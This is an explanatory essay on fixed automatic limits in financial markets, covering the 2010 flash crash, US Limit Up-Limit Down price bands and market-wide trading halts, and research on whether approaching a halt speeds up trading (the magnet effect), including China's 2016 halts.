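# Fixed automatic limits and the fast systems that adapt to them

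## Why fixed limits stand in for human reaction

A fixed limit is an automatic rule whose trigger, size and action people set in advance and which stays the same until people change it. For example, a household circuit breaker cuts the current when too much flows. Stock exchanges automatically stop trading when a price moves too far too quickly, and websites cap the number of requests a program may send each second. People use fixed limits where harm can happen faster than anyone could notice it and act.

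Exchanges and websites restrain actors (people, firms, programs or AI systems) that, unlike an electric current, can find out where a limit lies and change their strategy because of it. That change is adaptation, which is different from merely acting fast. The people who wrote the rule may need months or years to rewrite it. So it is an open question whether an automatic limit can replace human response without adapting quickly itself. Most of the evidence comes from financial markets, where programs trade in tiny fractions of a second under limits that the exchanges publish.

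### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell about 5% in five minutes and recovered over the next ten. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated this "flash crash" and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) on 30 September. Two weeks later, Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, described the evidence behind the report in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010).

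The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to Berman, buyers had standing orders for about 100,000 contracts that morning. The figure fell to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 by 2:40 p.m., and around 1,000 about four minutes later. At 2:32 a large investor had started to sell 75,000 contracts through a program with no check on price or time, and ordinary buyers could not keep up. It is unclear how much that order contributed to the crash. Nearly five years later, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation, against another trader in connection with the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

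At 2:45:28 an automatic rule stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME, the exchange that runs the contract, calls the rule "stop logic", after stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. The regulators' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that the rule pauses trading when the stop-loss orders about to go off would carry the price outside a preset range, 6 points either way. When trading resumed, the price climbed. Staff slides from the SEC (2010) put the start of the rebound at the pause.

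A five-second pause is ample time for programs to post new orders but barely enough for a person to read a screen. The pause may have caused the recovery, since the price rose after 2:45 even though the large seller still had about half of its contracts to sell. But buyers might have come back for the low prices alone, and there is no way to know what would have happened without the pause. The same rule had triggered several times in the financial crisis of autumn 2008, in what CFTC and SEC staff described as similar conditions, and those episodes had no comparison case either.

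The pause also covered only one contract on one exchange. While the E-mini recovered, hundreds of individual shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) collapsed, some of them to a penny. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, went from 23% down to 36% down in about a minute, and Berman found it hard to understand that nobody in the entire market could find $25 million to buy the stock at the first of those prices. Trading firms told the SEC's staff that they had stopped because they had run into their own limits on positions, risk and losses, and because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. Many had automatic pauses, which went off at different times and in different ways. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits. The fixed limit probably helped to end the fall in futures, but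 the firms' own uncoordinated limits helped to remove buyers and sellers from the market in shares.

The New York Stock Exchange also had a limit, which slowed trading in a share for a while after its price moved sharply. The preliminary report raised the possibility that the slowdown made matters worse because orders moved to other exchanges still running at full speed. The interviews did not support this. Firms said that the slowdowns worried them as a sign of trouble but did not stop them from trading elsewhere. These accounts come from the same firms that had withdrawn, so they may not be impartial.

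*“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) cites the September report's count of more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that went through between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 level. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel all of them. This human response came hours late and was possible only because exchanges can undo trades. It also treated nearly identical trades differently, since someone who bought at 59% below the 2:40 price kept the shares while someone who bought at 60% below lost them. The CFTC and SEC staffs wanted a procedure that was more consistent and predictable for investors. Predictability is a reason to fix a limit in advance even where speed doesn't matter, but it also lets investors plan around the limit.

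### The four parts of a limit

Every fixed limit has a quantity that it measures, a threshold, an action and a way back to normal. The E-mini's stop logic calculates the price that the market would reach if the waiting stop-loss orders were triggered. If that price is outside the 6-point range, trading stops, and a timer controls when it resumes. A household circuit breaker measures current and disconnects the circuit when the current exceeds its rating, but a person has to flip a switch to reconnect it.

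A designer can get any one of these wrong while the other parts work perfectly. For example, a limit can measure the wrong quantity. On 6 May the gap between the best buying and selling prices in the E-mini stayed very narrow even as prices plunged. The orders closest to the current price had looked steady for most of the afternoon, but the orders further away had disappeared. A limit based on the price gap would have registered no problem until almost the end.

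The threshold decides how much ordinary activity the limit disturbs. In the months after the crash the exchanges ran a pilot scheme that paused any large company's share that moved 10% or more within five minutes. On 6 May about 86% of securities had never traded as much as 10% away from their 2:40 price, so a line near there would have left most of the market alone and caught the worst cases. (The match is loose, because a share can drift 10% over a whole afternoon without setting off a five-minute rule.)

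An action can be too narrow, as the futures pause was for anyone who held shares. A way back can undo the benefit if trading restarts before buyers return, or cause new harm if the market stays shut while people need to sell. US exchanges later adopted price bands, which differ in all four parts and forbid trades outside a range around a recent average price.

### Three clocks

It helps to measure separately how fast an actor acts, how fast it learns and how fast people change the rule.

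The most obvious difference between people and fast systems is how quickly they act. In 2012 a new chip could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds, while a person needs about a second to notice a cue and respond to it, which is more than a million times as long. A fixed limit copes with this gap because people do the slow work of deciding what counts as danger and how to respond before an emergency starts. During the emergency, a machine only has to take a measurement and compare it with the limit, which it can do as fast as the trading system can trade.

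The learning clock measures how long an actor takes to discover a limit and change its strategy. A program that trades in microseconds can take months to adapt if its programmers revise it only twice a year. Adaptation can also be very quick, since a firm may study a published rule before it takes effect, and some programs adjust their own strategies from results without a programmer. The crash is poor evidence of how a limit works after traders adapt, because the five-second pause took them by surprise in a falling market, and the same pause might work differently on traders who had spent a year preparing for it.

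The revision lag is the time from when a limit stops working as intended to when its replacement takes effect. It depends on how fast the people in charge of the rule can act. After the crash, the SEC needed a dedicated team and three months just to gather the share-trading data into one database. The first pauses for individual shares started five weeks after the crash, and the price bands that replaced them took until April 2013.

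If actors learn more slowly than people revise the limit, people can keep up through ordinary committee work. If actors learn faster, the limit has to hold for a time against actors who know exactly where it is. Limits that protect only while actors behave as they did before the limit existed will weaken during that time, but a limit that physically blocks the harmful act doesn't depend on that earlier behavior.

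### Price moves too short for people

The flash crash lasted minutes, long enough for a person to watch it happen. The physicist Neil Johnson and his co-authors looked for price moves too fast for anyone to follow. Their main report is *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), and an earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), sets out the method. They searched US share prices, recorded to the millisecond, for runs in which a price ticked at least ten times in one direction without a reversal and moved by more than 0.8%. Between January 2006 and February 2011 they found 18,520 such crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, or roughly fourteen per trading day across all the stocks in the data. One crash and one spike that they illustrate took 25 milliseconds each.

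About ten times as many moves lasted between 100 and 200 milliseconds as between 900 and 1,000. The sizes of moves longer than a second fitted a power law, the distribution with many small cases and a few enormous ones that researchers usually find in market data. The fit broke down as Johnson and colleagues added shorter moves, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. The group concluded that below these durations people no longer take part and machines alone set the price.

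They backed this with a model in which *N* traders choose their moves by looking at the last *m* ups and downs of the price, which allows 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders share one, and the typical price swing grows with the square root of *N*. If there are more traders than strategies, many traders use the same ones, and swings grow in proportion to *N*. A hundred times as many traders then makes swings a hundred times as large, instead of ten. They argue that programs that must decide in milliseconds can consult only a short history, so *m* is small and the programs crowd into the same few strategies.

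The link to human reaction time is the weakest part of this account, because the data do not show who traded. The group inferred the absence of people from a change in the statistics at about the right duration. They acknowledged that other explanations might fit and that settling the matter could require records of who made each trade. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares 2007–08 with 2014 and 2021, still lists the behaviour of human traders as another possible mechanism. The counts also describe an older market, since they end two years before the US price bands came into force. Even so, nobody can step into a price move that is over in 25 milliseconds, whoever caused it. The same paper notes that markets have no real-time controller, which leaves rules chosen beforehand as the main protection.

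### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a general answer to how elaborate fixed rules must be. His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must cancel. A gardener with a heater and a vent can protect a greenhouse against cold and heat, but not against drought, however cleverly the gardener switches between them.

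Suppose a regulator has 3 responses to 12 disturbances, and any one response gives a different result for each disturbance. At least one response has to serve 4 or more of the disturbances, so at least 4 different results will occur however well the regulator chooses. In general, the number of different results cannot be lower than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. This seems to be a problem for a fixed limit, because it has only a few responses and cannot add more, while actors can keep inventing new disturbances.

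But the law applies only when one response gives different results for different disturbances. A trading halt produces the same result, no trades, whether the cause is a typing error, a panic or a fraud. A simple limit can therefore handle any number of disturbances in a complicated market if people will accept that result, including the loss of all the honest trades that the halt blocks. Even a regulator with enough responses to satisfy the law can fail, since it must still pick the right one in time.

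### Goodhart, Lucas and rules that change behaviour

The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, raised a different difficulty in 1975. He had watched stable statistical relationships between money and the rest of the economy break down once officials began using them to set policy, and he suggested that any regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Robert Lucas gave a reason in 1976. Economic models contain numbers that summarise how people behave, which economists estimate from past data. But that behaviour was a response to the rules of the time. If a rule changes, the numbers may change too, so the old model may not predict the new rule's effects.

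Suppose an exchange notices that trading programs sending more than 1,000 orders a second have nearly always malfunctioned, so it disconnects any program that passes 1,000. To avoid disconnection, firms will cap their programs at 950, including the faulty ones. The order count then stops being a sign of a fault, as Goodhart's law predicts, but faulty programs also stop sending more than 950 orders a second. The limit no longer helps the exchange detect faults, but it works better than before at keeping any one program from swamping the exchange's computers.

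Neither economist proved that every limit loses its effect. That happens only if actors have both a reason and the means to change their behaviour, and the argument does not show how much they will change it or how soon. Lucas thought that a government could hope to forecast responses to policy, but only for rules that it announced and that people understood.

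## How price bands and trading halts work

The price bands on US exchanges, called Limit Up-Limit Down, replaced the 10% pauses of the 2010 pilot scheme. That scheme measured completed trades, so at least one trade had to go through at a bad price before a pause began, and a single mistaken trade could pause trading in a share that had nothing wrong with it. Limit Up-Limit Down measures the prices of current offers to buy and sell, and exchanges refuse any trade outside the band. The SEC approved the system as a one-year trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019.

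### From the average price to the reopening auction

The reference price is normally the average price of all trades in the share over the previous five minutes. Every trade counts equally, so a minute of heavy trading affects the average more than a quiet one. The day's first reference price is the opening price on the exchange that lists the share, or the previous day's close if the share has no opening trade. Two data processors, which combine prices from all the US exchanges, calculate and publish the band for each share. The bands apply on every exchange, unlike the New York Stock Exchange's slowdown of 2010.

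The reference price moves in jumps because the processors update it only when the five-minute average is at least 1% away from the current reference and that reference has been in force for at least 30 seconds.

The width of the band depends on the share. Tier 1 contains the shares in two indexes of large US firms, the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, plus heavily traded exchange-traded funds. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else, including all funds that use borrowing or derivatives to multiply an index's daily moves. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current widths.

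| Previous day's closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

These widths double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day for Tier 1 and the cheapest Tier 2 shares. Until February 2020, they also doubled in the first 15 minutes.

For example, a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $50 can trade up to 5%, or $2.50, either side of that price, so between $47.50 and $52.50. If the five-minute average rises to $50.40, the band doesn't change, because the increase is less than 1%. If the average reaches $50.60, that becomes the new reference price and the band becomes $48.07 to $53.13.

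Now suppose takeover news pushes the highest bid in the market to $52.50 while the reference is still $50. The share enters a Limit State. For up to 15 seconds, the reference freezes and trades can take place only at $52.50. If sellers fill all the bids at that price, or the bidders cancel, normal trading continues. Otherwise the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, which stops trading in the share on every exchange. The 15 seconds are meant to distinguish a brief shortage of sellers from a real change in the share's value. Most of the traders who can respond in that time are programs.

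A Straddle State is a milder condition, in which only one side of the market has left the band. If the best bid is $49 and the lowest offer is $54, nobody can buy at $54, though an owner can still sell at $49. A Straddle State has no timer, but the listing exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal. Moise and Flaherty found no case of this in their data.

After a pause, the listing exchange reopens the share with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. Cboe, which runs several US exchanges, says in its *Limit Up/Down FAQ* that the auction has its own price limit. At first the price can go 5% beyond the band that set off the pause, or a little over $55 for the $50 share. If the orders cannot match within that limit, the auction runs for another five minutes and the limit widens by the same amount, to $57.75. A third round would raise the limit past $60.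 The reopening price becomes the new reference.

### A moving reference limits speed

A 5% band caps a rise at 5% only until the reference price moves, and the reference price follows the market price. Two idealised calculations, which ignore the pauses and the 1% rule, show how far a price could move in an hour.

In the simpler one, the price goes straight to the top of the band and the reference catches up once every five minutes. Each step multiplies the price by 1.05, and an hour has twelve steps:

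1.05^12 ≈ 1.80

The $50 share ends the hour at about $90.

In the other calculation, the reference is a continuous average of the last five minutes and the price always sits exactly 5% above it. Suppose that trades arrive at an even rate and the price grows steadily, by a factor of e^*g* every five minutes. The average over the last five minutes is then the current price multiplied by (1 − e^(−*g*))/*g*. For the price to stay 5% above that average,

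1.05 × (1 − e^(−*g*))/*g* = 1

which gives *g* ≈ 0.0984. Over twelve periods the price grows by a factor of e^(12 × 0.0984), or about 3.3, and the $50 share ends the hour at about $163. The rise is faster because a five-minute average of a steadily climbing price lags only about two and a half minutes behind it. A gap of 5% over two and a half minutes allows 2% a minute, while the stepped version allows 1%.

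A real share could not follow either path, because a price that stays at the band for 15 seconds triggers a pause. But pauses do not limit how far a price can move in total. If a share rose to the band, went through the Limit State and the pause, reopened at the auction's 5% limit and immediately repeated the cycle, it would gain 10.25% every five and a quarter minutes and nearly triple in an hour. A price that climbs by 1% a minute never even reaches a 5% band, because it stays roughly 2.5% to 4% above its reference, even with the 1% rule and the 30-second wait. After an hour it has risen by about 80%.

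The rule permits these rises, but they would need buyers willing to keep paying more and few owners tempted to sell. The band reliably prevents very fast moves. Procter & Gamble's one-minute slide in the flash crash could not happen under a 5% band. This gives buyers and sellers time to respond, so the band helps only if somebody uses that time.

### Limits measured from yesterday's close

Many exchanges outside the US set their limits around the previous day's closing price and keep them in place all day. Moise and Flaherty list Tokyo, Taiwan, Korea, Shanghai and Shenzhen among the exchanges that have used such daily limits. With a 10% daily limit, a share that closed at $50 can trade between $45 and $55 the next day. Trading doesn't stop at $55, but a buyer at that price may find no one willing to sell.

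A daily limit restricts how far a price can move in one day, but not over several days. If the share closes at $55, the next day's ceiling is $60.50, and closing at the ceiling five days in a row produces a total rise of 61%. When a company has become more valuable, the limit mostly delays the new price.

Researchers disagree about whether the delay calms markets. Lee and Kim (1995) found that limits reduced price swings in Korea, but Kim and Rhee (1997) found that limits in Tokyo did not reduce them and pushed trading into the following day. A fair comparison is hard because shares hit their limits on unusual days, and nobody can observe the same day without the limit.

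The US is about to add a limit of this kind at night. Several exchanges plan to trade for 23 hours a day, five days a week. In *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the SEC approved temporary bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern Time, expected to start on 6 December 2026. The exchanges will calculate each band once, from the closing price and the last normal-sized trade by 7:45 p.m. The floor is 20% below the lower of the two prices and the ceiling is 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $50 and that last trade is at $52, its overnight range is $40 to $62.40.

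The distance must also be at least $3 each way for shares that closed at $1 or more, so a $5 share could trade from $2 to $8. Reaching the band will not trigger a pause. The listing exchange can halt the share if its staff judge that necessary, but it then stays halted for the rest of the overnight session. The design fits a market with few traders, where a moving average might be based on a handful of trades and a pause might end with nobody to reopen the market. The exchanges intend to propose permanent rules after they have gathered data on how overnight trading works.

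Market-wide halts are also based on the previous close, but only falls in the S&P 500 index trigger them. The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out the rules. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop all trading in US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. If the index closes at 5,000, the thresholds the next day are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither can be triggered from 3:25 p.m. onwards, so a fall of 15% in the last half hour would not stop trading.

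The first version of these rules dates from 1988, the year after a stock market crash, and used a different index, the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The current thresholds took effect in 2013. Before the four halts of March 2020, the rules had stopped trading only once, in October 1997.

A halt across all shares avoids one weakness of the five-second futures pause in 2010, which left every other market running. But the rules for shares and futures still need to be coordinated. Until October 2020, the E-mini could fall no more than 5% overnight, while the first halt in shares came at 7%, so the futures price could get stuck at its limit and stop being informative before the share market opened. CME then raised its overnight limit to 7%. It also agreed to restart its share-index futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so share traders can see a live futures price for five minutes before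 their market reopens.

### What the early data showed

Moise and Flaherty compared four periods. From January to 6 May 2010, no market-wide limit applied to individual shares. From December 2012 to early April 2013, the 10% pauses were in force. From June to early August 2013, the new bands covered only Tier 1, for most of the day. From 12 May to 29 August 2014, they covered both tiers all day.

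In the 78 trading days of the 2014 period, Tier 1 had 302 Straddle States and Tier 2 had more than two million, despite its wider bands. Less-traded shares often have so few orders that the best bid and the best offer are far apart, and one of them lies outside the band. About 98% of the Tier 2 cases lasted less than five seconds, but over 4,000 lasted more than half an hour. The LULD Plan Operating Committee considers Straddle States much less important than pauses, since they mainly reflect a lack of orders. This is reasonable for the brief ones, but in a long one the band prevents a trade that both sides might have wanted.

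The average number of pauses per day fell from 0.44 to 0.21 in Tier 1 and rose from 0.49 to 29 in Tier 2. Part of the increase probably came from bad reference prices. If a share had no opening trade, the system at that time used the midpoint between the best bid and offer, which could be far from any price people would trade at. The new bands were also narrower than the old triggers for these shares. More than a third of Tier 2 pauses began between 9:45 and 9:50 a.m., just after the doubled opening bands shrank to their normal width, when unchanged offers that had been allowed at 9:44 could fall outside the band.

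The exchanges corrected the opening reference price in July 2016, but the doubled bands at the open lasted until February 2020, more than five years after the period when trading pauses had clustered just after those bands narrowed.

The bands also did not reduce the number of cancelled trades, which Moise and Flaherty used as a rough count of trades at plainly wrong prices. Once the bands covered everything, the average number was about 7 higher in Tier 1 and 10 higher in Tier 2 than during the period of the 10% pauses. This is weaker evidence against the bands than it seems, because cancellations as a share of all trades stayed level in Tier 1 and fell slightly in Tier 2, from 0.0018% to 0.0015%. In the summer of 2013, the number had dropped in both tiers although only Tier 1 had bands, so something other than the bands was affecting it. The data also include trades cancelled for reasons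 unrelated to price.

Still, the rules left room for errors. For a share above $50, exchanges could cancel a trade 3% away from a fair price, while the Tier 1 band allowed trades up to 5% from the reference. A mistaken trade 4% away could therefore go through and later be cancelled.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 Limit States in 2025. About 11% led to pauses, for a total of 10,763, or 43 a day, up 22% from 2024. The committee, whose members are the exchanges and FINRA, saw no need to recalibrate the bands, and no substantive amendment took effect that year. But prices also swung more in 2025 for most groups of shares, and it's impossible to tell from the number of pauses alone whether the market was more volatile or the thresholds were badly placed, or how many pauses prevented a loss.

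### Pauses that interfered with one another

On Monday 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after a plunge in Chinese markets. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 funds and shares, mostly exchange-traded funds.

Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. If the fund is cheaper than its shares, they buy the fund and sell the shares, or sell a similar fund, to lock in the difference. This becomes risky when they can't make one half of the trade. That morning, many shares opened late and others were paused, so firms could not be sure what the funds were worth or whether they could hedge a purchase. Some cut back their trading, which left fewer orders to absorb the selling, and prices hit the bands. Once a fund was paused, firms could no longer use it to hedge the others.

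Reopenings added to the disorder. If a fund reopened too low, its new reference price was also too low, and a recovery could hit the upper band and set off another pause. At the time, other exchanges could also resume trading after ten minutes if the listing exchange had not reopened the share. Since November 2017 they have had to wait for the listing exchange unless it has a technical failure, and the auction's widening price limits give that exchange a standard way to find a price. It is unclear how much of the disorder came from the pauses, since late openings and heavy selling would have made funds hard to price anyway. But the rules for pauses applied to each share separately, regardless of how many related shares had already stopped trading.

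### A band and a halt in a simulated market

Real markets rarely allow a clean comparison between a band, which blocks certain prices, and a halt, which blocks all trading. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, compared the two in a simulation. A thousand programmed traders take turns placing orders for a single share with a true value of 10,000. For part of each run, 15% of orders become mistaken sales at whatever price buyers offer. As the price drops, some traders start selling to limit their losses. When a limit was too loose to matter, the price fell by about 2,050 on average.

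The band and the halt used the same two settings, a range and a look-back time. With a range of 100 and a look-back of 10,000 turns, the price may not move more than 100 from where it stood 10,000 turns earlier. The band moves any order beyond that range to its edge. The halt stops all orders for a while once the price reaches the edge. At these settings, each kept the average fall to 315.

With a look-back of only 2,000 turns and the same range, the price fell by 1,296 under the band and by 869 under the halt. The price fell further under the band because the band moved sell orders to its lower edge, where each stayed for 10,000 turns unless someone bought. When the reference dropped before those orders expired, the edge dropped with it, and new sell orders collected at the lower price while the old ones remained above. These layers of unfilled orders then hindered a recovery.

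Mizuta and Yagi tested this explanation with a version of the band that cancels orders outside the range. With a narrow range of 20, the gap between the band and the halt almost disappeared. With a range of 100, it shrank only from 427 to 247, so the piled-up orders explain a good part, but not all, of the difference.

Something similar could happen on a real exchange. When an order's price crosses the band, Cboe by default moves the price to the band's edge. If the band later moves away, the order stays at that price unless the trader has asked for repeated repricing. But the US system freezes the reference price in a Limit State and stops trading after 15 seconds, so layers of orders have much less time to build up than they did in the simulation.

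The simulation results also match the arithmetic of the moving reference. A limit helped only if its range divided by its look-back time was less than the speed of the fall, about 0.052 per turn. With a look-back time of 10,000 turns, a range of 100 allows 0.01 per turn and worked well. A range of 1,000 allows 0.1 per turn, and the price fell as far as it did with no effective limit.

The advantage for halts applies to accidents like the simulated one, in which the mistaken orders stop after a set time whether or not the market is open, so a halt can outlast them. A real faulty program might start again when trading resumes, unless someone has switched it off. If the share's true value had fallen, a halt would only have postponed the drop. The simulated traders also ignore where the limit is, and none of them hurries to sell before a halt begins.

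## Whether trading speeds up as a halt comes near

A trader who wants to sell and expects a halt has a reason to sell at once, because she may otherwise have to hold the shares through the halt while the news gets worse. If enough traders sell early, their orders push the price to the threshold and trigger the halt. This hypothesis, that a nearby limit makes prices move towards it faster than they otherwise would, is called the magnet effect. If the effect is strong, the halt rule helps cause the emergencies it is meant to contain. Traders can adapt in this way without any experience of the rule, because the threshold is published.

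Even without a halt, a market that has fallen 6% is more likely to reach a 7% loss than one that has fallen 2%. The magnet effect is the claim that having a halt at 7% makes reaching it more likely still. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out that market-wide halts are so rare that researchers have turned to theoretical models to test this claim.

### Why a seller would hurry

Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, trace the idea to 1989, a year after US exchanges adopted market-wide halts. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled it formally in 1994. His traders have to buy or sell for reasons such as a need for cash, and have no private information about what a share is worth. With no risk of a halt, they split their orders between two trading periods, because a large order moves the price against the person who places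 it. If a halt might close the market before the second period, they shift orders into the first.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large the shift can be. A fund must sell 10,000 shares. Each 1,000 shares that it sells in a period lowers its price in that period by 1 cent, and each share still unsold when a halt begins will cost it 40 cents. If the fund sells *x* thousand shares in the first period and the chance of a halt before the second is *p*, its expected cost, in units of $10, is

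*x*² + (1 − *p*)(10 − *x*)² + 40*p*(10 − *x*)

With no chance of a halt, the cheapest plan is to sell 5,000 shares in each period. At a 10% chance, the fund should sell about 5,800 in the first period, and at 30% about 7,600. At 50% it should sell everything immediately. One fund selling early hardly affects the price, but if hundreds of funds make the same calculation, the extra selling lowers the price and raises the chance of a halt for all of them, giving each a reason to sell still more.

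This spiral could stop if buyers realise that the sellers only want cash and step in to buy at a bargain. It could also stop if sellers don't expect prices to move during a halt, because they would have less reason to hurry. The 40-cent cost needs a justification, since prices can rise during a halt as well as fall.

### A model with borrowed money

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to fear a halt even without panic or secret information. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains the mechanism with numbers.

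In the draft's main example, two groups trade a single stock for one day. The optimists, who are right about its prospects, start with 90% of the wealth. The pessimists expect its value to grow by 2% a day less than the optimists do. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock than they could with their own money, and the pessimists sell short, meaning they sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. If the price falls 5% from the start of the day, the market closes for the rest of the day.

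Optimists can borrow safely only while they can sell. They cannot sell during a halt, and a large enough fall in the stock's value would leave them owing more than they own, so they must be out of debt by the time trading stops. The pessimists then have no one to lend to and must put all their wealth into stock, which they will do only at a price that matches their low opinion of it.

For example, suppose that with three-quarters of the day left the stock is worth $100 to the optimists and $98.50 to the pessimists. While the market is open, the price is an average of the two, weighted by wealth:

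1 / (0.9/100 + 0.1/98.50) ≈ $99.85

If the market closes, the price has to drop to $98.50, however little money the pessimists have. Traders who foresee this sell beforehand, so the price starts falling before the halt. (The example keeps the 90% share fixed, but in the model it shrinks as the price falls and the optimists lose money.) In the draft's full calculation, the threat of a halt lowers the price by up to 1.2% with three-quarters of the day left, but by at most 0.3% with a quarter left, because the halt would then be shorter.

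The effect on volatility, the typical size of price changes, is much larger. The draft assumes that the stock's underlying value typically moves by 3% a day. Without a halt, the price's volatility peaks at about 3.2%. With one, it reaches 6% at the threshold early in the day and 4.5% late in the day. The possibility of a halt also makes the price more likely to hit the threshold within the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes. This increase is negligible far from the threshold, grows as the price falls, and disappears at the end, when the price would reach the threshold either way.

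The halt still makes days on which the highest and lowest prices are more than 6.5% apart rarer, but days with a range of 4.5% to 6.5% become more common. Whether people are better off overall depends on why they trade. A halt does harm if it prevents investors from passing risk to others who are more willing to bear it, but it can help if it stops people from betting on mistaken beliefs. In the draft, the optimists finish the day with an average of 90.36% of the wealth with the halt and 90.43% without it, so the halt slightly protects the mistaken pessimists.

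These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a loss of any size can happen during a halt. The draft also tests a version in which the value moves in 500 small steps, which limits how far it can fall and lets optimists safely keep some debt. In that version, a halt still lowers prices and raises volatility when optimists own 30% or 60% of the wealth. When they own 90%, as in the main example, a halt raises prices and lowers volatility. The model shows that a magnet effect can arise among well-informed traders, but not that every halt produces one.

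### Evidence that prices speed up

Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, believed they were the first to demonstrate the effect in market data. They examined intraday prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which has daily price limits. Share prices accelerated towards the upper limit as they approached it, but the evidence was weak near the lower limit. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for momentum, the tendency of rising prices to keep rising for a while, and it appeared again in data from another period.

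The model of borrowed money implies nearly the reverse. When Chen and his co-authors gave their market halts at both an upper and a lower threshold, volatility was highest near the lower one and lowest near the upper one. Under Taiwan's daily limit, buyers also have a different fear, that no one will sell at the limit price. Large investors who deliberately push a share to its limit could produce the same acceleration.

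The most famous case comes from China. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, lost 45% in the summer of 2015. In December the China Securities Regulatory Commission announced market-wide halts, which took effect on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5% up or down from the previous close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market would close for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27, and by 1:33 the index was down 7% and the market closed. On Thursday 7 January, the index was down 5% by 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening. Trading resumed at 9:57, and the index reached the 7% threshold a minute later. The regulator suspended the scheme that day, effective 8 January, so it lasted four trading days. The regulator revised the rule very quickly, though it only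 had to switch the limit off, not design a better one.

News and orders continue to arrive during a halt, so the reopening price includes moves that the halt postponed. This makes it harder to tell whether the first halt made traders rush to sell before the market closed for the day, as it appears to have done. On 7 January the index fell 5% within twelve minutes of the opening and another two percentage points over the next 16 minutes, so the decline slowed if the halt is counted. On 4 January the first 5% took 132 minutes of trading and the next two points took 21 minutes, so the decline sped up even counting the halt.

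Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, used second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures to study the minutes before the 5% halts. As the index approached the threshold, sudden jumps became more likely, but neither the chance of a price decrease nor ordinary volatility rose. In the last ten trading days of 2015, the main futures contract jumped in 13 of 2,700 minutes (0.48%). During the four days with halts, it jumped in 10 of 624 minutes (1.60%), and the average jump was more than twice as large.

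Trading volume rose from 52 contracts a minute to 81, but the number of contracts on offer at the best prices hardly changed. Jian and colleagues concluded that more traders wanted to deal immediately and no extra orders arrived to meet them, which fits the theory of the hurried seller. During an earlier large fall, which would have triggered a halt if the rule had existed, the distance to the threshold had no significant effect on jumps.

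That comparison is useful, but the evidence consists of only ten jumps in four days, when December's rate would have produced about three. The study also excludes everything after each 5% halt, reasonably, because the halt itself would distort the results. The findings therefore don't cover the trading after the halts that made the scheme notorious, which lasted six minutes on 4 January and one minute on 7 January.

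*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same episode, also found that the rule worked badly. It examined both days, including how trouble spread between China's two classes of shares, A-shares and B-shares. The halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to volatility and speculation, according to the study. Any study of this episode can draw on only two days of halts.

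Chen and his co-authors measured how far the US market was from its nearest threshold, so that they didn't have to depend on actual halts. Vereckey describes their results for E-mini futures trades between 2013 and 2020 in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market got closer to the threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and a large price move became more likely to be a fall. Volatility rose faster close to the threshold.

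This sample is much bigger than China's four days, but prices usually swing more on days when the market falls heavily, whether or not a halt is near. One way to separate the two explanations is to use the US rule that the first two halts can't be triggered after 3:25 p.m. If the threat of a halt drives the volatility, a market down 6% at 3:30 should be calmer than one down 6% at 3:00. But such afternoons are rare, and traders behave differently near the close for other reasons.

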